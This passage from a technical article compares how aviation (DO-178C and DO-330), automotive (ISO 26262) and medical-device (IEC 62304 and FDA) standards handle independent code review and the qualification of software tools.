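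DO-178B was also ambiguous about a tool's operational requirements, treating them like software requirements in one place and like higher-level system requirements in another. DO-330 separates these two levels of requirements. It is a separate document from DO-178C so that other industries can use it, provided they write their own rules for choosing a tool qualification level (TQL).

DO-178B applied the same qualification rules to every verification tool, regardless of how much other work a project dropped because of it. DO-178C split these tools between criteria 2 and 3 so that the rules take the dropped work into account.

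### What DO-330 requires at each level

The upper four tool qualification levels in DO-330, TQL-4 to TQL-1, resemble DO-178C's software Levels D to A, but TQL-5 has no real counterpart. The table follows Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of the argument behind DO-330.

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| TQL-5 | Operational requirements; installation, verification and validation in the user's environment; basic version control and quality assurance |
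| TQL-4 | Tool requirements; plans; tests that cover those requirements; change control and problem reporting |
| TQL-3 | Low-level requirements and architecture; source-code review; statement coverage |
| TQL-2 | Decision coverage; verifiable low-level requirements and source code; independence for 16 objectives |
| TQL-1 | MC/DC; closer analysis of the tests of outside components; independence for 11 more objectives |

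At TQL-5, the evidence is about the tool in use. For the coding-standard checker, the project's engineers write tool operational requirements, which describe what the tool must do for its users. One requirement might be that the checker reports every number other than 0 or 1 that appears directly in the code. To verify the checker against its requirements, the engineers install it on the project's workstations and run it on files with such numbers and files without them.

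The project must also validate the tool by confirming that its operational requirements are enough for the certification credit claimed. Suppose a project's coding standard has 90 rules and the operational requirements for its automated checker cover 80 of them. The checker can pass every test, but a person must still check the other ten rules. DO-178C has no equivalent step for airborne software because the people responsible for the whole aircraft system validate the software's requirements.

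According to Holloway and Graydon, TQL-5 has 14 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D software. Besides the work just described, engineers must identify and archive the version of the tool they use, and quality-assurance staff must independently confirm that the work followed its plans. The project must also agree on its approach with the authority and examine known faults in the tool. TQL-5 does not require anyone to review the tool's design or source code.

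TQL-5 requires surprisingly little of a tool that replaces a check on Level A software. Cofer found that researchers in formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind proof tools, tended to think the requirements for verification tools were much stricter than they are. DO-333, the DO-178C supplement on formal methods, requires the method to be sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it may be false. The evidence for soundness usually comes from published academic papers. Tool qualification covers whether a particular program applies the method correctly, and at TQL-5 the evidence for this consists of test cases.

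The filters are the main justification for this light treatment, but they protect some uses better than others. If the coding-standard checker fails, reviewers and testers still examine the same code. An MC/DC tool has no such backup, yet it too needs only TQL-5. A false coverage figure can hide the need for another test and so leave an existing fault in the limiter.

TQL-4 is the first level at which the tool's developer has to supply evidence. It adds tool requirements, which must cover every function in the tool, whereas operational requirements need to cover only the functions the user wants. The developer must check that any extra functions don't interfere with the ones the user relies on. The developer must also plan the work, show that tests cover all of the tool requirements, and define how the tool responds to errors. For example, a proof tool that runs out of time should report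 that it has no result, and a tester would overload it to make sure it never reports "proved" instead. TQL-4 doesn't require anyone to review the tool's source code.

That review begins at TQL-3. The developer writes low-level requirements and an architecture for the tool, and reviewers check the source code against both, as well as against coding standards, and look for internal errors. The tests must execute every statement and exercise the data and control links between components. Quality-assurance staff take on three more objectives, as they do when airborne software moves from Level D to Level C.

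TQL-2 adds decision coverage and requires someone other than the developer of each item to satisfy 16 of the objectives that already applied at TQL-3. TQL-1 adds MC/DC and extends the independence requirement to another 11 objectives, for a total of 27, compared with 25 verification objectives for Level A software. Holloway and Graydon place every difference between TQL-2 and TQL-1 in the confidence argument, as they do for the differences between Levels B and A of DO-178C.

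At TQL-2 and TQL-1, DO-330 also addresses a workstation tool's reliance on outside components, such as the operating system's routines for opening files and allocating memory. Airborne software seldom has this difficulty. Under the older rules, Kornecki had asked whether the code to be verified included the operating system, and had recommended identifying and verifying the routines a tool calls. DO-330 similarly requires reviewers at both levels to check that the developer has identified the outside components and correctly defined the connections to them. At TQL-1, they also confirm that the tests exercise each outside function the tool uses. In exchange, DO-330 drops the Level A objective on object code that engineers cannot trace to source.

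Developers use tools to build and test their tools, which could lead to an endless chain of qualification. DO-330 simplifies the rules for this second layer of tools. A tool that could insert an error into the tool being qualified needs the same TQL as that tool. A tool that could only miss an error needs TQL-5, even if the developer uses its result to drop other work, because criterion 2 doesn't apply at this layer.

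### Checking a tool's output with another tool

The gap between TQL-1 and TQL-5 gives projects a strong reason to avoid qualifying a code generator. Cofer outlines an alternative in which the generator stays unqualified and a separate, qualified tool compares each piece of generated code with the diagram. The checking tool cannot insert an error into the aircraft, so TQL-5 may be enough even at Level A.

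In the limiter example, the checker would reject a generated value of 500 where the diagram has 5000. According to Pothon's summary, DO-330's advice on such arrangements covers four concerns.

The checker may not cover every objective that applies to the code. For instance, comparing the code with the diagram doesn't show how much memory the code uses, so the project has to determine that another way. The project must also run the checker with the settings and under the conditions it was qualified for.

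The two tools may also share a weakness. If both read the diagram with the same software library and the library misreads 5000 as 500, the checker will miss the generator's mistake. Separate development teams, separate processes or different technical approaches reduce this risk. The generator must not be able to interfere with the checker while it runs. The separation between the tools has to be stronger where the objective requires independence.

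In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) studied the same idea for model checkers, which search the possible states of a design to see whether a property always holds. They had the model checker write out its proof in a form that a separate program could check, and looked into qualifying that program instead of the model checker. Formal-methods tools had rarely been qualified before, according to NASA's web page for the study, *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, so the study included a simulated qualification of one model checker.

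A project might instead run two different tools on the same problem and accept the result when they agree. DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative method, but there is no settled practice for using them. Cofer answered "probably" to the question of whether either tool would still need qualification. Pothon reports that members of the Forum for Aeronautical Software struggled to agree on an information paper about the subject, and that the forum withdrew the proposal.

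### Tool developers and tool users

DO-330 divides the work between the company that makes a tool and the project that uses it. The user decides whether the tool needs qualification and at what level, installs it, validates it in the project's own environment and deals with the certification authority. The developer writes the tool's detailed requirements, design and code, and verifies them. Each keeps plans, controls versions and carries out quality assurance for its own part of the work.

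The division suits a tool made to order for a project, because the user can write the operational requirements first and the developer can build to them. A commercial vendor has to develop its product before it knows who will use it. DO-330 therefore has the vendor write a general set of operational requirements and verify the tool against it. The user then adds the project's own requirements, including any limits on how its engineers may use the tool, and validates the tool against the combined set.

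Vendors sell their share of the evidence as a qualification kit. Rapita Systems, which sells such kits, warns that they generally don't cover all of a tool's features, so customers should check that the kit covers every feature their project uses. Some kits also include material to help with the user's objectives, such as ready-made tests, but no kit can complete those objectives, because only the user can state what certification credit the project wants and show that the tool works on the project's own machines.

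At TQL-5, a user can in principle qualify a tool without the vendor's help, since all the evidence concerns the tool in use. The objective to examine known faults is hard to meet alone, because the vendor usually has the only full list of them. The committee kept the objective anyway because a known fault might limit the credit the tool deserves. From TQL-4 upwards, the user needs the developer's evidence or must compensate for what is missing. If a project uses a commercial proof tool on Level A software, whether it can drop its low-level tests may therefore depend on what evidence the vendor will provide.

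Large tools often combine functions that need different qualification levels, such as generating code, drawing diagrams and producing reports. DO-330 lets the applicant qualify only some functions, or qualify them at different levels, if a protection mechanism keeps those qualified less rigorously, or not at all, from affecting the others. Developers can provide this protection by separating the functions in memory and time, or by switching some of them off. If no function needs a level stricter than TQL-5, the protection rules don't apply.

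### New versions and changed environments

The certification authority accepts a tool only for a stated use on a particular system, so each new project has to make its own case for qualifying it. Kornecki saw this as a serious obstacle, because a company could more easily justify the cost of qualifying a development tool if it could do so once and use the result everywhere. DO-330 keeps the rule but makes it less costly to follow. Pothon advises companies to separately package the evidence that doesn't depend on a particular user, so that the next project can reuse it.

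How much of the earlier work a project can reuse depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the project must do |
|---|---|
| None: same version, data, operational requirements and environment, and the same or a lower TQL | Confirm that all of this holds |
| The user's environment, such as a workstation upgrade | Show that the developer's test environment still represents the user's, and reassess the verification and validation done in use |
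| The tool itself | Analyse the effect of the change and decide which verification to repeat |

The user can handle a change of environment alone, so the project does not have to go back to the vendor every time the company replaces its computers. A new version of the tool is harder to handle. If the vendor of the coding-standard checker corrects one rule and can show that the others are unaffected, the project may need to repeat only a few tests. Without information from the vendor, the sensible course is to rerun them all.

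Changing a tool's settings can matter as much as changing its version. The FAA's comparison of DO-178B with DO-178C says that a different set of code-generator options may alter the source or object code, and that the applicant should analyse the effect. DO-178C also requires projects to specify these options in their plans, even for an unqualified generator. Pothon says specifying them can be important when another tool verifies the generator's output, despite the objection that it is pointless if the output is verified anyway.

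EASA sets transition rules for tools qualified under DO-178B when an applicant modifies older software and wants to declare it equivalent to DO-178C. A development tool can stay under its old process if the software level for which it was qualified matches or exceeds the new TQL. A verification tool can also stay under its old process if it now needs only TQL-5, but one that now needs TQL-4 must be requalified under DO-330. On a Level A or B project, TQL-4 applies to any older verification tool whose results the applicant uses to drop work beyond the check the tool itself performs.

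## Review and tool confidence in cars: ISO 26262

DO-178C attaches independence to particular checks, such as the comparison of source code with its low-level requirements. Under ISO 26262, engineers on the project verify the software with methods that Part 6 of the standard recommends. Other people then judge whether the project has shown that the product is safe, and the standard attaches independence to this judgment. Part 2 calls their work "confirmation measures" and grades how independent they must be, from I0 to I3.

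*Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compares ISO 26262 with DO-254, aviation's standard for electronic hardware. The paper notes that ISO 26262 calls for independence only in the confirmation measures, and cites this as one reason the standard achieves a lower level of integrity in verification than DO-254. It finds the two standards equal in process assurance, which is DO-254's counterpart of quality assurance.

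A second person usually looks at the code. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, describes reviewers as typically project members other than the author. This is closer to good practice than to a graded rule.

Suppose a car's lane-keeping system may command at most 5000 units of steering torque above 60 km/h, and the carmaker has rated the function ASIL D. The code for this limit is the same few lines as the rudder limiter, with a speed condition in place of the flight condition.

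### Methods for verifying a unit

A software unit is a piece small enough to design and test by itself, such as the limiter. Part 6 requires evidence that, among other things, the unit's design meets its requirements, the source code matches the design, and the unit does nothing unintended. It lists 14 methods for obtaining that evidence. *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022), a handbook from Ansys, which sells a code generator, reproduces the list. In the table, "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against.

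| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | ++ | + | o | o |
| Pair programming | + | + | + | + |
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Control-flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Data-flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Static analysis by abstract interpretation | + | + | + | + |
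| Requirements-based test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Interface test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault-injection test | + | + | + | ++ |
| Resource-usage evaluation | + | + | + | ++ |
| Back-to-back test of model against code, if applicable | + | + | ++ | ++ |

People read the code in walk-throughs, pair programming and inspections. A walk-through is a less formal review with colleagues, while an inspection follows a set procedure. As the ASIL rises, the standard recommends inspections rather than walk-throughs, so that the most safety-critical code gets a more formal review.

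ISO 26262 highly recommends static code analysis and two kinds of test at every ASIL. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, is at most "recommended", even at ASIL D. Abstract interpretation works out, without running a program, what values its variables could take. It could find the 16-bit overflow that reversed the rudder command, but it too is only "recommended" at every ASIL.

In a fault-injection test, engineers corrupt a variable, a line of code or a processor register to see how the unit responds. In a back-to-back test, they feed the same inputs to a design model and the code, and compare the results.

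ISO 26262 has separate lists for structural coverage and for how testers choose their inputs. Statement coverage is highly recommended at ASIL A and B, branch coverage from B to D, and MC/DC only at D. Testers should derive cases from the requirements at every ASIL. Testing boundary values, such as a request of 4999 for the limiter, is recommended at ASIL A and highly recommended from B upwards.

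### What "highly recommended" obliges

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018) explains how to read the standard's lists of methods. When entries are numbered 1, 2, 3, a company must apply every method recommended for its ASIL, or explain why a substitute or a shorter selection meets the requirement. Entries labelled 1a, 1b, 1c are alternatives. The company must apply an appropriate combination of methods, should prefer the more strongly recommended ones, and must explain why the combination is enough. It may use a single method if it can justify doing so, and it may use methods that are not on the list.

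All 14 methods for unit verification are alternatives, so an ASIL D project isn't strictly required to have anyone inspect the limiter's code. It could combine a proof, static analysis and tests, and argue that together they provide the same evidence as an inspection. It must still provide evidence that the code matches the design. DO-178C allows similar freedom over methods, but a public authority has to agree to the choice.

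ZVEI explains that ISO 26262 is not a condition for a vehicle's type approval, so no approval authority has to agree in advance to how a company applies it. Companies follow the standard because most supply contracts demand it and because of product law. In Germany, a manufacturer must pay for damage unless it can prove that it developed the product by state-of-the-art methods, and ZVEI notes that, strictly, only a judge could decide whether ISO 26262 was necessary in a given case. A company that skips code inspection must therefore persuade its safety assessor and its customer, and perhaps a court years later. This probably makes companies more cautious than the text of the standard requires.

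The list of methods also has a footnote on source code generated from a design model. It lets engineers apply walk-throughs, pair programming and inspections to the model instead of the code, provided they have evidence that justifies confidence in the generator.

### Confirmation measures and their independence

42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, an article from a Chinese automotive site, distinguishes three confirmation measures. A confirmation review checks an important document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety plan, against the requirements of ISO 26262. A functional safety audit checks whether the project carried out its planned processes. In the broader functional safety assessment, the assessor uses the results of the reviews and audits to judge whether the safety measures are suitable and whether the product achieves functional safety.

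| Grade | Who must carry out the measure |
|---|---|
| I0 | The measure is advisable but optional; if the company carries it out, someone other than the author must do it |
| I1 | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Someone from another team, who does not report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product |

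The required grade generally rises with the ASIL. The assessment has no required grade at ASIL A, and needs I0 at B, I2 at C and I3 at D. The review of the hazard analysis is an exception: it needs I3 at every ASIL. This makes sense because the hazard analysis determines the ASIL, and an underestimate would weaken every later rule.

A project can't avoid the higher grades by dividing up the work. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements and develop one of them to ASIL B. Omnex's *ISO 26262:2018 Overview for Functional Safety Engineers* (2019), a training course, explains that the confirmation measures still follow the ASIL of the original safety goal, which is D in this case.

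None of this requires an independent reviewer to read the limiter's code. According to ZVEI, the confirmation reviews that concern software cover the safety plan, the safety analyses, the safety concept and the safety case, which is the documented argument that the product is safe. The assessor may also see the code review report, but typically relies on its results. If the programmer and a colleague on the same team both misread the speed condition, an assessor from another company would receive a clean report and have little chance of noticing the error. The I3 grade is therefore more like DO-178C's quality assurance and the authority's audits than DO-178C's independent code review.

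According to the association ZVEI, the industry has no qualification scheme for assessors and relies on their experience and reputation. ZVEI advises companies to involve the assessor early. Under ISO 26262, companies should start planning the assessment no later than system-level development.

### Rating the use of a tool

The rules on tools are in clause 11, "Confidence in the use of software tools", of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018). The company using a tool answers two questions about each use.

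Tool impact (TI) depends on whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into the safety-related software or fail to detect one. The company may choose TI1 only if it can argue that neither could happen. Otherwise the use is TI2. A program for booking meeting rooms would be TI1, while a compiler or a test tool is TI2.

Tool error detection (TD) rates the company's confidence that a safeguard, inside the tool or elsewhere in the development process, will prevent or reveal a tool malfunction. The company chooses TD1 if its confidence is high, TD2 if it is medium, and TD3 in all other cases. The tool impact and TD ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

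| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool use rated TCL1 needs no qualification, while one rated TCL3 needs the most. The ASIL does not affect this rating, only the company's later choice of how to qualify the tool.

The names of the tool confidence levels (TCLs) cause confusion. *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, a blog post from Siemens, which sells chip-design tools, criticises claims that a tool has "achieved" TCL2, or that TCL2 is better than TCL1 because it involves more rigour. A higher TCL means only that fewer of the tool's possible errors would be caught in a particular use.

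### Four ways to qualify a tool

For uses at TCL2 and TCL3, clause 11 offers four methods. The table gives the recommendations at TCL3, as Ansys reproduces them.

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Validation of the tool | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Development of the tool to a safety standard | + | + | ++ | ++ |

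Increased confidence from use is based on a documented history of the tool in comparable work. Evaluating the development process means examining how the vendor built the tool. Validation means showing that the tool meets its own requirements, typically by running a test suite. In the last method, the vendor builds the tool to a standard such as ISO 26262 or DO-178C. According to a footnote, no safety standard fully fits tool development, so the vendor selects the relevant parts.

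For tools at TCL3, ISO 26262 favors a history of use and an evaluation of the tool's development process up to ASIL B, then favors validation and development to a safety standard from ASIL C. For tools at TCL2, this shift comes between ASIL C and ASIL D, so a good record of use is still preferred at ASIL C. According to Siemens, the 2018 edition stopped highly recommending development to a safety standard for TCL2 tools.

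Ansys concludes that an ASIL D project must choose one of the two highly recommended methods. That is a little stricter than the general rules in Part 2, under which the four methods are alternatives and the company should prefer the more strongly recommended ones and justify its choice. Siemens chose validation for its own tools, arguing that tests examine the tool itself, while an audited process gives only indirect confidence because people don't always follow it. However, tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include.

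### One code generator, four arrangements

Suppose the engineers draw the steering limiter as a model and a conventional code generator turns it into C. A faulty generator could write 500 where the model has 5000, so its impact is TI2. The rest of its classification depends on what the project does with the C code, and ZVEI works through four arrangements.

| What the project does with the generated code | TD | TCL | Qualification |
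|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing systematic | TD3 | TCL3 | Needed |
| Verifies it fully, with reviews, static analysis and tests that reach the required coverage | TD1 | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Checks it with a separate tool made for that generator | TD1 | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Generates it again with a second generator and compares the results | TD1 | TCL1 | Not needed |

The generator is the same program in every row, but its rating depends on its place in a chain of tools and checks. If the project verifies the code fully, it can argue for TCL1. If it stops the reviews and keeps only some of the tests, its confidence in detecting a fault may fall to medium, which gives TCL2. If it stops checking altogether, the use is TCL3. ZVEI warns that removing even a redundant tool from the chain may invalidate the argument for the rating.

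A generator rated TCL1 needs no qualification, but the project must still review its output, because that review was part of the reason for the rating. To stop reviewing the code, the project must qualify the generator or replace the review with another adequate check. Ansys qualified its own generator, and argues that users can then drop code reviews and back-to-back tests.

ZVEI's second row also needs some care, because complete MC/DC didn't reveal the 500 in the rudder limiter. A coverage figure alone therefore can't justify TD1 for that fault. Comparing the 500 with the model in review, or testing with 4999, gives much better grounds for TD1.

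Vendors often offer a rating in advance, and clause 11 has a subclause on whether such a predetermined rating is valid. *What Is Automotive Tool Confidence Level 1?* (McLellan, 2016) describes how the chip-design company Cadence prepared TCL1 documentation for whole flows of its tools, covering a typical tool chain, the possible failures and the measures that would catch them. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, evaluated the documents. Customers can adapt the analysis to their own flows instead of starting from scratch.

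The saving lasts only while the customer's flow matches the vendor's. Siemens advises customers to compare the two before relying on such a certificate, and to distrust certificates that claim to cover all future versions of a tool. In *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Devel*, Bagnara, of the University of Parma and the tool vendor BUGSENG, calls talk of certified tools a "pure and simple marketing hoax", because only the user can qualify a tool, in the context where the user applies it.

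### A toolchain of 37 tools

*ISO 26262*, a 2012 paper on toolchain analysis by Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, gives an example of the effect of extra checks in a real project. It covers 37 tools that an automotive project used to develop software close to the hardware. Four of its five authors worked at Validas, which sells the program they used for the analysis, and the fifth worked at the chip maker Infineon.

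They first recorded 136 distinct uses of the tools, from writing requirements to maintenance. For each use that could affect safety, they listed the errors that could in principle occur, such as a compiler producing faulty code. They then looked throughout the tool chain for checks that would reveal each error and restrictions that would prevent it. They rated each tool by its worst remaining error.

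Their smaller example, a tool chain for testing, shows why the analysis has to be so detailed. A compiler translates both the product's code and the extra code that runs the tests. If it introduces an error into the product's code, a test will very likely fail, but if it introduces one into the test code, the tests may pass when they should fail, and a fault in the product goes undetected. They suggest running the tests at least once before release with a different compiler and a different coverage tool. They caution that two compilers may share a component, such as a commercial program for reading source code, and so fail together.

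In the industrial project, the developers who used the tools reviewed a draft of the analysis and rejected some of the proposed checks as unworkable. Based only on checks the project already performed, 11 of the 37 tools were rated TCL2 or TCL3 and needed qualification. The team then added checks and restrictions, most of which took little effort. Ten of the 11 dropped to TCL1, and one stayed at TCL2.

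The analysis took an average of two days per tool. For comparison, Slotosch and colleagues applied a set of default ratings from the literature, which covered 25 of the 37 tools and would have required qualification for 12 of those 25. At an assumed ten days each, qualification would take 120 days. They estimated that their own method would take 60 days for the same 25 tools, with two days to analyse each tool and ten to qualify the one that still needed it. Analysing all 37 tools at the same average would raise this to 84 days, but there is no comparable total for the default ratings because they don't cover the other 12 tools.

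Neither figure includes the labour of repeating the added checks for every later release. One check required a user to inspect a log file to confirm that each call to the compiler used the right options, and a person might do that less attentively after many repetitions. The study shows convincingly that a project can rearrange its process to avoid most qualification, but not how many tool errors the new arrangement would catch, because nobody tested it by planting errors in the tool chain.

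### How the scheme differs from aviation's

Slotosch and colleagues say ISO 26262 stands apart because it considers whether other steps in the process would detect a tool's errors. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems from which ISO 26262 derives, companies classify each tool in isolation and must qualify any tool in the top class. DO-178C's five levels likewise don't depend on whether a later step would catch the tool's error. But aviation also exempts a tool from qualification if someone verifies its output, so the contrast is smaller than it sounds. ISO 26262 replaces that yes-or-no test with three degrees of confidence.

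A larger difference is which tools each scheme treats most strictly. Aviation treats a tool that can insert an error much more strictly than one that can only miss an error, while ISO 26262 classes both as TI2. ZVEI's example is a static analyser that looks for out-of-bounds array accesses and could miss one. If no other test targets that kind of error, the analyser's use is rated TCL3, the same as for a code generator whose output nobody checks. In aviation, the same analyser could qualify at TQL-5. The automotive scheme seems more sensible here, because an error that the analyser misses and no other test catches reaches the product just as an inserted one would.

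ISO 26262 is better than the aviation scheme at picking out the tool uses that deserve attention, but it then demands much less. For a code generator at TCL3 in an ASIL D project, validation with a test suite can be enough. The aviation counterpart, TQL-1, also requires evidence about how the developer designed, reviewed and tested the generator.

The obvious objection to the scheme is that a company can avoid qualifying a tool by overrating its ability to detect the tool's errors. Clause 11 doesn't quantify a "high degree of confidence", and the company that chooses TD1 saves money by doing so. Siemens calls the TD rating subjective and thinks a vendor can hardly claim TD1 without solid evidence, because the vendor doesn't control the customer's process.

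Defenders of the scheme can answer that the checks behind an honest TD1 rating are more valuable than a certificate. A test that compares the limiter's output with its requirement will catch a fault from the generator, the compiler or the engineer who drew the model, whereas qualifying the generator addresses only the first. The German software company itemis takes this view in *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* and advises companies to exhaust the checks in their process before they qualify any tool. A company using a tool must also explain its reasoning in a written evaluation, which ZVEI expects to be detailed enough for others to follow and justify the result.

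This answer is persuasive when the check leaves evidence that someone else can examine, such as a test with a stated input and expected output, but weaker when the check depends on a person's attention. A project that claims TD1 because engineers review all the generated code is making a claim about how well they read, and the clause doesn't require anyone to measure that. An assessor can see the claim in the written evaluation but, without data on missed faults, can judge only whether it sounds reasonable.

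### The third edition

The 2018 edition is still in force. In its July 2026 *Automotive Standards Update*, Omnex, the consultancy that also runs the training course, reported that the committee planned a second draft of the next edition for the last quarter of 2026. A formal draft for international voting would follow at the end of 2027, and publication in the second quarter of 2028. Part 6, on software, had attracted the most comments, around 300.

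Part 8 is going through the same process. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a catalogue entry for the working draft, shows that a comment period closed on 3 March 2026. The draft's scope still includes confidence in the use of software tools. The committee's drafts are not public, and neither the catalogue entry nor Omnex's account mentions a change to clause 11, so it is unclear whether the two questions and the three levels will change.

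Omnex also lists gaps that it thinks the committees need to address, including the validation of machine learning, the handover between car and driver, and safety checks while the car is running. None of the gaps concerns the tools that companies use to write or check the car's software.

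## Review and tool validation in medical devices: IEC 62304

IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to verify most of their code and keep track of their tools. Unlike the aviation and automotive rules, it has no grades of independence to determine who must check the code, and no qualification procedure to determine when a manufacturer may trust a tool.

IEC deliberately left these matters out of IEC 62304. An annex compares the standard with the more general IEC 61508, which recommends techniques and tools and sets levels of independence between people. The annex states that IEC 62304 makes "no recommendation concerning independence" between those who verify software and those who design it. Readers may use IEC 61508 as a source of good methods and tools. Elsewhere in the text, "independent" describes a separate software system used as a safeguard, and "qualification" describes a way of testing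 the product.

### What each class requires

One example is an infusion pump whose software limits the flow of a strong painkiller to 10 millilitres an hour. The motor takes whole-number inputs, with 500 units for each millilitre per hour, so the limit is 5000 units. The code is the same few lines as the rudder limiter's, except that a condition for the drug replaces the flight condition. An overdose could kill the patient, and nothing outside the software would prevent it, so the software belongs in class C.

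| What the manufacturer must do | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan which items to verify, how, when and against what criteria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the whole software system against its requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set methods and acceptance criteria for software units, verify the units and document the results | No | Yes | Yes |
| Control the tools and settings that could affect the software | No | Yes | Yes |
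| Plan for the defects typical of the chosen programming technology | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write a detailed design for each unit and verify it | No | No | Yes |
| Apply extra acceptance criteria to units | No | No | Yes |
| Name the development standards, methods and tools in the plan | No | No | Yes |

Class A does not require the limiter to be verified as a separate unit. Class B does, but there may be no detailed design, so the limiter is checked against the software requirements and the architecture. Only class C requires a detailed design, which is similar to aviation's low-level requirements. IEC advises making it detailed enough that the programmer does not have to improvise design decisions.

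The extra criteria in class C cover eight topics, including the initialisation of variables, memory overflows and boundary conditions. They apply where the design contains such features and as appropriate. For the limiter, they would lead someone to consider what happens at requests of 4999, 5000 and 5001.

The manufacturer chooses how to verify a unit. Testing is one option under the clause, so the manufacturer may also use review or static analysis, and no one has to read the limiter's code, even in class C. The standard also sets no measure of structural coverage. A manufacturer that tests its units must evaluate whether the test procedures are adequate (the 2006 edition used the word "correctness"), but the programmer who wrote the limiter and its tests may do this evaluation. At Level A in aviation, a second person would have to confirm that the test procedures are correct.

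These requirements can vary within one program. If the manufacturer can explain how it keeps the pump's usage log from interfering with the limiter, it may put the log in a lower class and skip its unit verification.

Software already on the market can follow a shorter route. The manufacturer assesses reports from the field, the risks of continued use and the gaps in its records, then decides which gaps are worth filling. At a minimum, it must have records of system tests. IEC reasons that detailed design and unit verification reduce risk mainly while people are writing or restructuring the code, and that doing them afterwards, in isolation, may produce documents without improving safety. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but reading the code late could still reveal an error, such as a 500 in the limiter that should be 5000.

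### Keeping track of tools

In classes B and C, the manufacturer must put tools and settings under version control if they could affect the device's software. IEC's examples are compiler versions, build files and environment settings. The manufacturer must also document the procedure and environment that produced each release. In every class, system test records must list the relevant test tools and identify the person responsible for running the test and recording its result.

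An investigator could use these records years later to identify the compiler that built the pump's software and the tool that tested it, but the records are not evidence that either tool worked correctly.

The standard is stricter about software that ends up inside the device. It uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for ready-made components and for older code without adequate development records. For software in classes B and C, the manufacturer must specify what it needs from each SOUP component and, if a failure could contribute to a hazard, examine the supplier's published list of known faults. SOUP includes a mathematics library that runs in the pump but not the program that tests the pump, so these clauses don't require anyone to look up the test program's known faults, although even TQL-5 in aviation includes that step.

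### Where independence comes from

IEC leaves the duties missing from IEC 62304 to other standards. It considers the independence of personnel to be covered by ISO 13485, the standard for device makers' quality systems, and leaves any requirement for an independent safety assessor to ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risks. But a manufacturer can comply with IEC 62304 without using ISO 13485, because it can instead use a national quality standard or a quality system required by national regulation.

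Manufacturers must follow ISO 14971, the risk management standard. IEC found no consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, so its guidance is to assume that the failure happens and set the probability at 1. Having a second person review the code therefore doesn't lower the risk estimate or change the limiter's safety class.

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, sets more specific rules for a pump. As reproduced in IEC 62304, they require the plan for verifying safety functions to state the verification tools, the coverage criteria and the appropriate level of independence for the people doing the work. The manufacturer must also use "suitably validated tools" to implement each risk control measure, including the limiter. The developer still decides what level of independence is appropriate and which tools count as suitably validated.

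IEC 60601-1 has stricter rules for validation, which checks whether the complete device does what its users need. The person in overall charge of validation must be independent of the design team, and no designer may be responsible for validating their own design. The manufacturer must also record the professional relationships between the validation and design teams. But validation tests the whole pump, so the people who carry it out might run the pump at several flow rates without ever seeing the limiter's code.

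These rules don't apply when the software is itself the medical device. If a hospital used a phone app to calculate the same painkiller dose, a mistake could be just as deadly and the app could also be in class C, but IEC 60601-1 wouldn't require its developer to plan for independent verification.

### The American rule on design review

Until February 2026, US regulation explicitly required independence in design reviews. Each formal review had to include representatives of all the functions concerned with that stage of the design, as well as someone without direct responsibility for the stage (FDA, 2014). The engineers responsible for the pump's design therefore could not review it by themselves.

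The replacement regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026, removes most of the old text and incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 instead. When commenters noted that the proposal had dropped the requirement for a reviewer from outside the stage under review, the FDA (2024) agreed that the final rule does not include it. ISO 13485 calls for representatives of the functions concerned and other specialist personnel. A pump company could satisfy that with a designer, a tester and a drug specialist who had all worked on the stage under review.

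The agency defended the change by saying it gives companies flexibility to balance their staff and resources against "the important contribution of independent review", and it left the choice of reviewers to them. It also expects design review in a successful quality system to be similar to what companies did under the old rule. A company that already invites an independent reviewer has good reason to continue, but an inspector who finds none at a review can no longer cite an explicit requirement for one.

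Code review loses less than it might appear to, because a design review examines the results of a stage, including verification data, at major decision points in the project. The outside reviewer might have asked why no test used a request of 4999, but the old rule never required that person to read the limiter's code. Both versions of the rule also exempt most devices in class I, the lowest US regulatory class. The US classes are separate from IEC 62304's software classes.

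The old regulation exempted reports of internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews from inspection. The FDA declined to keep that exemption in the new regulation, so an inspector can now read what a company's own auditors wrote about its reviews.

### Validating software under ISO 13485

ISO 13485 also requires manufacturers to validate their software tools. Three of its clauses cover software used in the quality system, in production, and for monitoring and measurement. Validation means showing that the software is fit for its intended use, and the effort must be proportionate to the risk of that use. The standard defines no levels like aviation's TQLs or the automotive TCLs.

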